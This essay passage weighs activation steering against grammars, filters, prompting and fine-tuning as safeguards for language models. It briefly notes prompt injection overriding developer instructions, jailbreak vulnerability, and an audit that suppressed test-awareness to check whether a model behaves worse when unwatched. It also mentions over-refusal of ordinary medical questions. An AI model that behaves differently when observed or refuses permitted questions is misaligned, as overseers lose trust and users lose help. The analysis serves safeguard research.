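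Tool use shows how steering and a grammar can share a task. When a model calls a tool, such as a calendar or a search engine, a program accepts the call only if it has the right form. A grammar can guarantee that form, but it can't determine whether the user's request needed a call. *ASA* (2026) uses steering to influence the switch from ordinary text to a tool call, and warns that later layers can weaken the added signal, especially under strict constraints or adversarial prompts.

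Many important rules concern meaning, which a grammar or permission check can't capture. A filter can block a patient's name but may miss a phrase that identifies her, such as "the mayor's youngest daughter". A list of permitted strings can't separate true statements from false ones, or a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose from a poisoner's. A developer can train a classifier to recognise violations, but it will make mistakes too. External mechanisms are better than steering for rules that a program can check exactly, but every available method can fail on rules about meaning.

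### Replies on behalf of steering

Prompting and fine-tuning don't guarantee compliance either. With prompting alone, the six models in the DIAL tests passed between 53% and 83% of IFEval prompts. *VerIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow checkable instructions, and the model still failed 15.5% of the prompts. A developer who rejects steering because it allows exceptions should, for the same reason, reject prompting or fine-tuning as the sole safeguard.

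Steering may have an advantage over a written instruction because a user can't delete a steering vector by typing. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that malicious text in a prompt can override the developer's instructions, and that later fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's safeguards. But the user's text still changes the activations to which the developer adds the vector, and in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, steering against overrefusal left models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

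Imperfect safeguards can also work well together. Suppose steering alone lets through 5% of violations and a filter alone lets through 10%. If they fail independently, only 0.5% get through both. But if the filter also misses every disguised request that gets past steering, all 5% get through. Safeguards that depend on the model's activations may share such a weakness, so developers have to test them together.

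The remaining argument for steering is that it takes little compute and is reversible. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering is a form of model adaptation, like prompting and fine-tuning, and compare these methods by eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, efficiency and reversibility. Steering rates well for reversibility, whereas full fine-tuning is hard to undo. If a vector meant as a safeguard makes a medical chatbot refuse ordinary questions, the operator can switch the vector off within minutes.

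Ostermann and colleagues also rate difference-in-means steering positively for reliability, while they consider the evidence for prompting mixed. Their positive rating means that studies have commonly demonstrated reliability under standard settings, not that the method works on every input. Even so, the rating is hard to reconcile with Braun's finding that about a third of test inputs moved the wrong way. It therefore supports considering steering for everyday adaptation, but not trusting it to enforce a hard constraint.

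Reversibility also makes steering convenient for auditing, where developers want to change a model temporarily and observe the effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, to find out whether the model would behave worse if it was less likely to recognise a test. An auditor can tolerate runs in which steering has no effect, because they only make the measurement less precise, but a hospital that used steering to protect its records could not, because any such run could expose them.
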